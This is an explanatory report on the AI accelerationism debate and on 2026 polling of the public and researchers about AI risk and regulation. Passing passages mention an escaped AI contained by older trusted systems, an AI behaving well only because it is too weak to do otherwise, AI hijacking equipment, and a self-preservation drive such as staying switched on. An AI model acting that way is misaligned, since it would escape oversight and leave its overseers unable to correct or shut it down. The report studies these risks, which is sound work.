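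Accelerationists have two decent answers. The first is that delay is also irreversible, because people who die waiting for a cure cannot be brought back. That is true for each of those people, but humanity would survive an overly cautious policy, and governments could repeal it. The second is that smaller disasters would come before a large one. If each generation of AI is only a little stronger than the last, developers can learn from failures while they are still harmless, and could use older, trusted systems running on far more chips to contain a new one that escaped.

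This second answer is the better one, and the disagreement depends mainly on whether it is right. That depends on how much extra power a system gains from extra intelligence, and on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Developers would draw the wrong lesson from an AI that behaves well because it is too weak to get away with anything else. If progress is gradual and failures are easy to see, competition may well correct most of them in time, but there may be only one trial if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Someone unsure which of these is true shouldn't let the argument push their risk estimate close to zero.

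A safety rule also doesn't require the central planning that Hayek criticized, because an official can insist on a test before release without knowing how to run an AI company. Nielsen observes that people have been quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, including very profitable ones, and mentions asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments did much of that work, but they acted after the damage had begun to show, so these cases are also examples of trial and error.

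### Concentrated power and other builders

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the number one threat to start-ups. As start-up investors they have an obvious interest, but critics of Amodei's pacing plan share their worry that only large companies can afford to comply.

Lawmakers usually exempt smaller developers from AI rules. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million for a modified version of an existing model. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) rejected the common complaint that the bill threatened open-source AI, since even Meta's Llama 3 was probably below the limit. He objected instead that the bill would have missed models like the leading one that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained for about $6 million. A threshold low enough to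 cover such models would also cover small companies.

Leaving AI unregulated doesn't keep power spread out either. In a September 2026 post, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence", and they got there without a licensing law to protect them. Training costs and access to chips kept others out. Townhall endorsed his post while describing AI as one of the most competitive sectors in America, which is hard to reconcile with a duopoly at the frontier.

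Many companies see freely available models as the remedy. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations published a letter supporting open weights, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. More than 270 had signed by August 3, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Truthout, a left-wing site, doubts that open weights would change who owns the most powerful systems. Open weights give users more independence but make errors harder to correct. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

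The duopoly Sacks described also undercuts the claim that others will build anyway. If two companies are far ahead and pulling away, as he wrote, they could agree to slow frontier development for a while. China remains the main exception, but as in the AI companies' own version of the argument, it supports only staying ahead of Chinese developers, not building without restriction.

### Defensive acceleration

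Buterin accepts much of this argument. He thinks that even a decade of delay in technology would do great harm, and that slowing everything down can't last, because whoever cheats gets ahead. But he concludes that people should choose which technologies to speed up, an approach he calls d/acc, for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential acceleration.

The idea is to favor technologies that help people protect themselves without handing power to a central authority. His examples include filtered indoor air, early detection of viruses in wastewater, vaccines with open-source recipes, and more secure software. He thinks that where attack is easier than defense, people live under constant threat of catastrophe until someone offers to protect them and takes permanent control. So he criticizes e/acc for ignoring whether technologies favor attack or defense, and critics of e/acc for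 trusting central control, which he considers dangerous in itself.

The strongest objection he met came from people who expect superintelligence within a few years, before anyone can build all these defenses. In January 2025 he responded by proposing two kinds of rules. He would begin with legal liability for users and probably also for the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give almost everyone a reason to secure their computers.

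If that proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stopped them from running unless three international bodies, at least one of them not tied to any military, all signed an authorization every week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, which would make it hard for a government to exempt its own army. Buterin regards armies as the most likely source of an AI disaster. The switch would be little burden to developers until someone used it.

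Buterin still held this view in December 2025, when he opposed Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers and argued for building a pause button instead, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. His position shows that a person can place a very high value on speed and still have a limited appetite for extinction risk. The position has two weaknesses. First, many technologies serve attack and defense equally well. For example, an AI that finds software flaws for defenders to repair will also find them for attackers. Second, the pause button only helps if the signatories recognize the critical moment in time, a problem it shares with trial and error.

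### Häggström's charge against Amodei

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has applied the word "accelerationism" to people who are much more worried about AI than Andreessen is. In *Full speed ahead!*, he criticizes Bostrom's paper on timing and Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Amodei expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a data center", perhaps within a year or a few years. He describes many dangers, including AI systems with the wrong goals, misuse, concentrated power and mass unemployment, and suggests ways to reduce each. But he treats continued progress as the only way forward. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei commits himself to the AI race on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

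Häggström admires Amodei's openness about the risks but thinks Amodei is unfair to people who are more pessimistic. Amodei accuses some of them of sounding like science fiction, and Häggström asks how anyone could discuss a country of geniuses in a data center without sounding like it. Amodei also argues that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about its behavior turn out wrong. Häggström calls this an appeal to authority and wants to hear what Amodei has learned in the laboratory that makes disaster less likely. He is right to ask, because if AI is as unpredictable as Amodei believes, confident predictions of both doom and safety are less credible.

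His deeper objection is that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks Amodei's heroic closing paragraph shows the kind of personality that might go ahead without asking. An accelerationist could reply that nobody has asked the sick whether they consent to a delay. That is a reason to ask the public about both the gamble and the delay, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide for everyone.

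Amodei is not an accelerationist in the usual sense. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing AI models, according to The American Conservative, and in September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down. Even then, he agreed with accelerationists that holding back has downsides. But he called building too fast reckless and wrote that the preceding months had convinced him the risks required more prudence, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

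### Where accelerationists stood in 2026

Andreessen has become much more powerful since he wrote the manifesto. According to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call his firm before they do anything about AI, and a former official said its chief lobbyist could in effect veto proposed rules. The White House denies this. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Andreessen in May to make the case for AI to the public, he stumbled and then called it a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, much as he had in 2023. He appears not to have responded publicly to the September warnings.

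Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference in San Francisco to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). A week earlier he had suggested that AI companies were stressing security because they had security products to sell. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are racing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian start-up Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by any other name", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

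Hardly any of these people ask for no rules at all. Gomez complained about who would write the standards. The super PAC Leading the Future, which Andreessen's firm helps fund, campaigns for a single national framework in place of state laws. Sacks supports light-touch rules. He accepted a voluntary 30-day review of new models and the accord Trump signed with the industry, and he wants product liability to remain in force. Calls for unrestricted acceleration are now more often slogans about speed than legislative proposals.

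Sacks's answer to Amodei was also less accelerationist than its tone suggested. He did not dispute the danger, writing that he couldn't see what the companies saw in their labs. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he told them, they should "go ahead" and slow down, but without an exemption from antitrust law or a government approval process. Andreessen had written in 2023 that any deceleration would cost lives, an argument that applies to a voluntary slowdown as much as to a compulsory one. Sacks objects to the government's power to impose a delay, and he could object to that whether he thought the risk of catastrophe was 1% or 20%.

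## How large the public and AI researchers think the risks are

Americans are more negative about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them personally. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults by ABC, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, but respondents were almost evenly split on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Ipsos used a probability panel, whose members it draws at random, so the results should be more representative than those of a survey that anyone can volunteer for.

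Many more people called AI extremely bad for society (17%) than extremely good (2%). Democrats were the most worried, but the parties differed less on AI than they do on many other subjects.

| | AI is bad for society | High risk of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 33% |
| Democrats | 63% | 40% |
| Independents | 58% | 34% |
| Republicans | 47% | 24% |

Among people under 30, 65% called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those 40 and older.

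Someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still expect AI to put other people out of work, so the two sets of answers don't conflict. People also tend to be gloomier about the country than about their own lives on subjects such as crime. That tendency can't fully explain the difference, though, because a gap also appears when people are asked about someone else. In a survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American.

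Other polls are more negative about AI's personal effects. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) also found more pessimism than optimism about AI's effects on both society and respondents personally. Both pollsters asked about the future, while ABC asked whether AI is good for people now, and some people may like today's AI but worry about its future effects. But this can't fully explain the difference, because YouGov (2026) also asked how AI will affect people's lives and found opinion split.

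### Which risks people have in mind

The ABC poll also asked people to rate various risks. The share calling the risk high was 73% for hacking of secure computer systems, 65% for the elimination of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction. People were generally less hopeful about the benefits, with 34% seeing a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier and 13% that it would create many new jobs.

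Whether someone calls a risk "high" may depend on their risk appetite as well as their estimate of its probability. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both put the risk at 5%. Ana, who would accept only 1%, might well call that high, while Ben, who would accept 20%, might not. The 33% who see a high risk of extinction could therefore include people who think it very unlikely but consider any real chance of it too much.

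Most people do not mention extinction when they describe AI's risks in their own words. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% rated the risks to society as high and 25% rated the benefits as high. When Pew asked those who rated the risks as high for their main reason, the most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% worried about being able to tell what is true, and 17%, or about a tenth of all adults, doubted that people could control AI.

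The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 13 areas that AI might affect over the next ten years. Medical research was the only one in which more people expected good effects than bad, by 57% to 16%. Personal privacy had the worst result, with 69% expecting harm. On competition with China, 43% expected a negative effect and 5% a positive one. This is awkward for the Trump administration, which defends fast development as the way to beat China, although some respondents may have meant that AI would make the rivalry more dangerous, not that America would lose it.

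### Why Ipsos and Pew found different Americas

In 2025 Ipsos found that 42% of Americans agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% disagreed. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Journalists reported each result as the state of American opinion.

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults in October 2025 and had an AI interviewer ask what they were thinking of when they answered. Most were thinking of tools like ChatGPT, and others of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Their answers depended more on whether they had considered society as well as individuals. Among people who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered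 society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven overstates the contrast when it calls these results nearly opposite, since the second group is fairly evenly divided. The interviews also can't show that thinking about society makes people more negative, because someone who already dislikes AI may cite society's problems when asked for reasons. And the replication didn't quite reproduce the Ipsos result, since 50% agreed overall and only 20% disagreed, about half the share that disagreed in the Ipsos poll.

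Still, the basic explanation is plausible, and an NBC News poll supports it. NBC asked 1,000 registered voters about the benefits and costs of AI itself, not of AI products, and 57% said the costs were greater while 34% said the benefits were (The Washington Times, 2026). The question otherwise resembles the Ipsos one, but NBC asked only voters, and did so in early 2026, when opinion may have become more negative.

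Pew Research Center (2026) asks how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", so the question is about a trend and not simply about AI in general. A person can think a product is worth having and still be uneasy that it is turning up everywhere, so the same person could give the favorable answer to Ipsos and the worried one to Pew.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. In the ABC poll three weeks later, almost everyone gave a positive or negative answer, and 42% were favorable, nearly four times the Reuters share. Many people without a firm view apparently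 lean toward "good" when they have to pick, so the ABC poll makes the public look both more hostile to AI and much more favorable to it than the Reuters poll does.

### Whether Americans are becoming more worried

In late September 2026, two weeks after Dario Amodei's essay and President Trump's "hoax" post, the AP-NORC Center used a probability panel to ask 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast, 8% said too slow and about a quarter said about right. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

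The AI companies' warnings seem to have had little effect on the share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly. In February, 63% already said so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), even though respondents could say they weren't sure, and 16% did. In a YouGov poll in May, the figure was 71%.

However, the parties may have moved apart. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Trump's attacks on the warnings in September could have persuaded some Republicans, but the pollsters used different methods, so the difference between their results is weak evidence of this.

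Gallup has asked a similar question for longer, in an annual survey with Bentley University. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and rose again to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The 2026 share is almost the same as in 2023, except among adults aged 18 to 29, where it rose from 30% to 47%, with an 11-point increase in the last year alone. Among all adults, 52% still say AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

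The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years was 42% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March 2026 survey and 39% in its June and July survey, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among the 1,241 people who took both surveys, the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Many people therefore changed their answers, and perhaps their minds, within four months, even though the total barely moved.

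Both survey waves came before the Hugging Face breach became public, so they don't capture any fear it caused. In the summer, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who fear AI may avoid it. Adults under 30 used AI slightly more than average, so lack of experience doesn't explain their pessimism.

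### Where people are more optimistic

Americans are unusually wary of AI by international standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data about AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from the spring of 2025. In that survey, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. This question about products tends to produce favorable answers, but comparing countries is still fair as long as people everywhere read it in roughly the same way.

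Optimism is highest in Asia. More than 80% of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and in Southeast Asia more people are excited than nervous about AI products. Europeans are less enthusiastic, but between 2022 and 2025 the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain.

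People can become both more excited and more nervous about AI. Across the 30 countries, 52% said AI products made them nervous, also slightly more than the year before. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points, while excitement there rose by only 2.

Trust in government may partly explain these differences. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the countries, while 81% of Singaporeans did. Two people who think AI is equally powerful could estimate the danger differently if only one expects competent officials to control it. But Singaporeans may also be more satisfied with institutions generally, and a comparison of national averages can't separate the two explanations.

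Some of the contrast could come from the samples. Stanford HAI warns that another online survey, of workers in 47 countries, overrepresents young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. The Ipsos data probably has the same problem, since Ipsos also interviews mostly online.

A newer Ipsos survey for Google asked people to choose between two priorities. Worldwide, 58% preferred fostering advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI, and 41% preferred protecting industries through regulation. India, South Africa and Ireland were among the few countries that leaned toward regulation. The answers are weak evidence of how much people fear AI, because the question presented regulation only as a way to protect industries and didn't mention safety.

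### How many people expect extinction

Poll results differ most on the worst outcome, that AI destroys humanity. In October 2025, Yahoo and YouGov asked how likely this was, as Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reported. In the early summer of 2026, The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In mid-September 2026, Politico's pollster, Public First, asked 2,064 adults how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown.

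| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument | Extinction is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk of extinction | 33% |
| Politico/Public First | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | Destruction is somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| Politico/Public First | At least a moderate risk | 63% |

The same poll produced both the lowest figure, 17%, which an accelerationist could truthfully cite, and the highest, 63%, which a campaigner for a ban could.

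The Yahoo/YouGov answers also suggest that people use "likely" loosely. Of the respondents, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% called both likely. To many of them, "somewhat likely" may have meant little more than "possible".

Survey questions that ask for a number avoid vague words, but the answers can be hard to interpret. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. These figures differ because many people gave a very low probability, while a smaller number gave very high ones that pulled up the mean. Some of the high answers may not be estimates, since people often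 say "50%" when they have no idea.

The choice of figure makes a large difference to policy. Someone whose maximum acceptable risk is 2%, as Scott Aaronson's was in 2023, would accept a 1% risk and refuse a 15% one. Saying that the public put its p(doom) at 26% would be wrong, because most people gave a lower number.

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't treat it as urgent. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list. Jain's title says that these voters don't care. They may have other reasons, such as expecting the danger to be far off or feeling powerless. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who brought up the film *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks.

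### What AI researchers estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their median p(doom) was 5%, lower than the public's median of 15% that year and lower than most figures company insiders have given since.

The researchers' answers also depended on wording. AI Impacts asked some of them about a narrower event, in which the catastrophe happens because humans can't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, twice the 5% for the broader question. A narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that contains it. Spelling out how things could go wrong presumably made the danger easier to imagine. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the 5% as the researchers' considered view.

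Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, as may those who think the worry is silly, and nobody knows which effect was larger. The survey is also three years old, and the AI systems its respondents knew could do far less than today's.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 answers (10%). The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can turn off if it misbehaves. The other saw future AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. People in the first group tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and to want advanced AI sooner.

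The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any goal. Field concludes that better communication should start with such concepts.

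That may be right, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about safety. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship that Field also belonged to, so they were bound to be both knowledgeable and concerned. Not knowing the concepts also didn't mean being indifferent, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

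### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much more alarming numbers. They questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments take no additional measures. Dangerous AI capabilities got the highest estimate, 21.5%, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks.

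"Catastrophic" here includes outcomes far milder than extinction: more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to privacy or democracy. For comparison, four American technology companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. An expert could give a 20% chance of catastrophe in this sense and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

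Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting tournaments, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that small changes to the definition could move individual risks above or below 10%. Their study's figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, as happened in the Rethink Priorities survey. The experts estimated probabilities only for risks in their own field. Someone who has studied bioweapons for years may know the danger best, but probably chose the subject because it seemed dangerous.

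Comparing the two scenarios is more useful than looking at the absolute numbers, because the same people answered both using the same definitions. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective safety measures, the experts' probability fell from about 22% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 17% to 7% for competition between developers. The experts therefore believe that policy can remove around half of these risks, and they would agree with Amodei that the danger depends on what people do about it. However, each of them had to guess which measures "pragmatic" covered.

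### Experts and the public compared

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. The experts were people in the United States who had recently written for or presented at AI conferences. Pew Research Center (2025) compares the two groups' views of the next 20 years, and the AI Index reproduces the main results.

| Area | Experts expecting a positive effect | Public expecting a positive effect |
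|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The experts may be more optimistic because they understand the technology better. They also earn their living from it, and people who thought AI would do harm on balance are less likely to have gone into the field. Among the experts, 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64% of the public.

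The optimism of Pew's experts is compatible with the Delphi study, because someone can expect AI to improve medicine and the economy and still see a one-in-five chance of a disaster. The two studies also surveyed different kinds of experts. Pew recruited from AI conferences, while the Delphi panelists rated risks they specialized in.

The public is gloomier than experts about AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, also described in the AI Index, suggests that it expects AI to become less powerful than experts do. When the two groups disagreed about AI's future capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, experts thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public said 10%. One exception was mathematics, where the public gave AI a better chance than experts did of solving a major problem by 2030.

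Most of the gap is therefore about how AI will affect people's lives rather than how capable it will be. Evidence of faster progress might bring the public's forecasts closer to the experts', but people who expect AI to take jobs and erode human abilities would then have more reason to worry.

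## Ban, mandatory standards or no rules: what voters choose

The most detailed evidence on which AI policy voters want, rather than how worried they are, comes from a June 2026 poll reported in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). It asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between three approaches, two at a time. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and only users would be responsible for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", which are mandatory standards, developers of the most advanced models would have to adopt safety and security measures, including some that prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control. Under the "ban", building systems more powerful than existing ones would be illegal until research proved them safe.

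| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | Standards, 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | A ban, 63% to 17% | 19% |

The majority therefore ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Voting theorists call standards a Condorcet winner because a majority prefers them to each alternative. Majority preferences can also form a cycle with no overall winner, as they would have if voters had preferred standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and no regulation to standards.

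Individual voters may not share the majority's ranking. The institute marks no subsamples for these questions, so the same people apparently answered all three. Of these voters, 66% chose standards over a ban and 63% chose a ban over no regulation. The two shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% and at most 63% made both choices. By the same method, and assuming that people answered consistently, standards are the first choice of between 44% and 66% of voters.

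A ban loses much of its support when standards are an option. At least 42% of voters chose a ban over no regulation but not over standards. The AI Policy Institute, in its report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), interprets the 63% support for a ban over no regulation as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition, and the 42% figure supports this interpretation. But the result doesn't favor accelerationists either, since hardly any of these voters preferred no regulation to standards.

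Democrats, Republicans and independents all rank the three options in the same order. Democrats preferred a ban to no regulation by 73% to 11% and Republicans by 56% to 24%, a 17-point difference in support for the ban. That is wider than the 11-point gap on export controls that the institute reports as the largest in the study when it calls partisan differences negligible.

The institute recruited its respondents from opt-in panels. Its 4.2-point margin of error accounts for chance but not for how volunteers may differ from other voters. Chance can't explain leads of 45 points or more, but the results by age raise doubts about the sample. Concern about AI rises from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older, whereas the ABC and AP-NORC polls, which used probability panels, found young people more negative than older ones. The questions differ, but the reversal suggests that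 the institute's young volunteers may be unusual. Only 50% of them preferred mandatory government review of new models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters, so the poll may understate support for strict rules. The institute points out that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in and could have the same bias.

TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes the AI Policy Institute as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. In the institute's *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network uses its January results to argue for legislation. But a university poll without this advocacy interest also found support for safety rules. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac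 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What the three options left out

The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording contains no counterargument. The standards option doesn't mention drawbacks such as slower innovation or an advantage for China, so the 78% measures support for standards when no drawbacks are stated.

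Eight other questions in the poll did give arguments for and against a measure, such as safety tests before release or protection for whistleblowers. Support ranged from 55% to 71%, and opposition never exceeded 26%. Most voters still wanted rules after reading the objections, though by smaller margins.

The no-regulation option is also more extreme than what most opponents of new rules want. It places all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while David Sacks, for example, wants AI companies to remain subject to product liability. Milder alternatives got more support. In separate questions, 22% chose voluntary over required government review of new models, 24% preferred standards that companies write and check themselves to government standards, and 20% chose a light-touch approach in which the government steps in mainly after problems occur. These options are much closer to the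 Trump administration's policy, so support for that policy in this poll is nearer a fifth of voters than 8%. The stricter option still won each time, with 62% to 68%, and it won by wide margins among Republicans too.

A poll can also leave out the lenient options. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked Republican voters how the federal government should approach "risky AI systems" (ARI, 2026). Half chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose neither. Anyone who wanted voluntary testing or ordinary liability law had to pick "neither" or something stricter, so the results don't show that the 91% who chose review or approval prefer them to lighter rules.

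The ban's label, by contrast, sounds stricter than its wording. The AI Policy Institute calls it an "outright ban" in its charts, but voters read that it would apply "for the time being" and end once research had proved more powerful systems safe. Like the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, it is conditional, but it covers far more. It would stop every system more powerful than those of June 2026, including ordinary upgrades to chatbots. The poll therefore can't show how a ban on superintelligence alone would do against mandatory standards.

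### Why 82% and 21% can both be right

In the same poll, 82% of voters agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. Although this resembles a conditional ban, only 21% chose the ban over standards. At least 48% of voters must have both agreed with the statement and preferred standards to a ban.

The format explains some of this. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them (acquiescence bias). The statement also mentioned no drawback, which made it easy to agree with. Between 82% and 86% agreed with each of the poll's three statements of this kind about control. One of them combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The 84% who agreed may not all believe the first claim, so their answers are poor evidence of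 how large they think the risk is.

The two items also forbid different things. A voter might want a better chatbot next year and still object to a machine smarter than people, but the ban would stop both. The ban would also make building such systems illegal, while the statement only covers what companies "should not" do, with no mention of a law or penalty.

The alternative offered may matter more than either of these. The standards option promised guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. Someone who wants companies to demonstrate control could choose standards because they seem to guarantee it, without giving up new AI in the meantime. The question presents these guardrails as available, but one of the main disagreements among experts is whether anyone knows how to build them for AI that is smarter than humans. A voter who shared Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that nobody can yet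 control superintelligence would have no reason to find the standards option reassuring.

Pollsters could test these explanations by changing one feature at a time. For example, they could ask voters to choose between mandatory standards and a ban only on smarter-than-human AI, which would last until its developers show they can control it. If far more than 21% chose this ban, the breadth of the original one would explain much of its unpopularity. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll comes closest to this test. It found that 64% opposed superhuman AI either permanently or until it is safe, but it did not offer mandatory standards as an alternative.

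### Data centers with and without safeguards

The AI Policy Institute ran similar comparisons for the data centers that train and run AI. Two questions offered an identically worded ban on new data centers in the respondent's community, each with a different alternative. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centers. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and other requirements, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centers.

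At least 19% of voters therefore chose the ban in one question and not in the other. Rules for AI systems would not reduce a data center's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, so some of the opposition must be about AI or the companies that build it. But the regulated option also included job protections, such as worker retraining, and some voters may have changed their answer because of those. The questions can't separate concern about dangerous AI from concern about losing work to it.

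The institute overstates one of these results. It writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails, but the only alternative in that question was a data center without guardrails. When respondents could refuse a data center, 54% of Republicans still chose the regulated one, while Democrats split 44% to 44% between the regulated one and none.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 49% of adults opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% did neither. The question offered no alternative, and the share opposed falls between the two results for the ban.

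### How wording changes opinion on preemption

Polls on whether federal law should override state AI laws seem to contradict one another. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, announced that 76% of voters wanted a single national policy. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (June 2025) reported that 55% opposed a ten-year moratorium on state rules and 18% supported it. A year later, 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

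| Sponsor | Key words | Result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | "a single, national policy for developing AI models" | 76% in favor | Represents technology companies' leaders, and favors one national standard |
| Institute for Family Studies | "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 18% in favor, 55% against | Has warned publicly against preemption |
| AI Policy Institute | "States should not be allowed to regulate AI" | 16% in favor | Advocates more caution in AI development |

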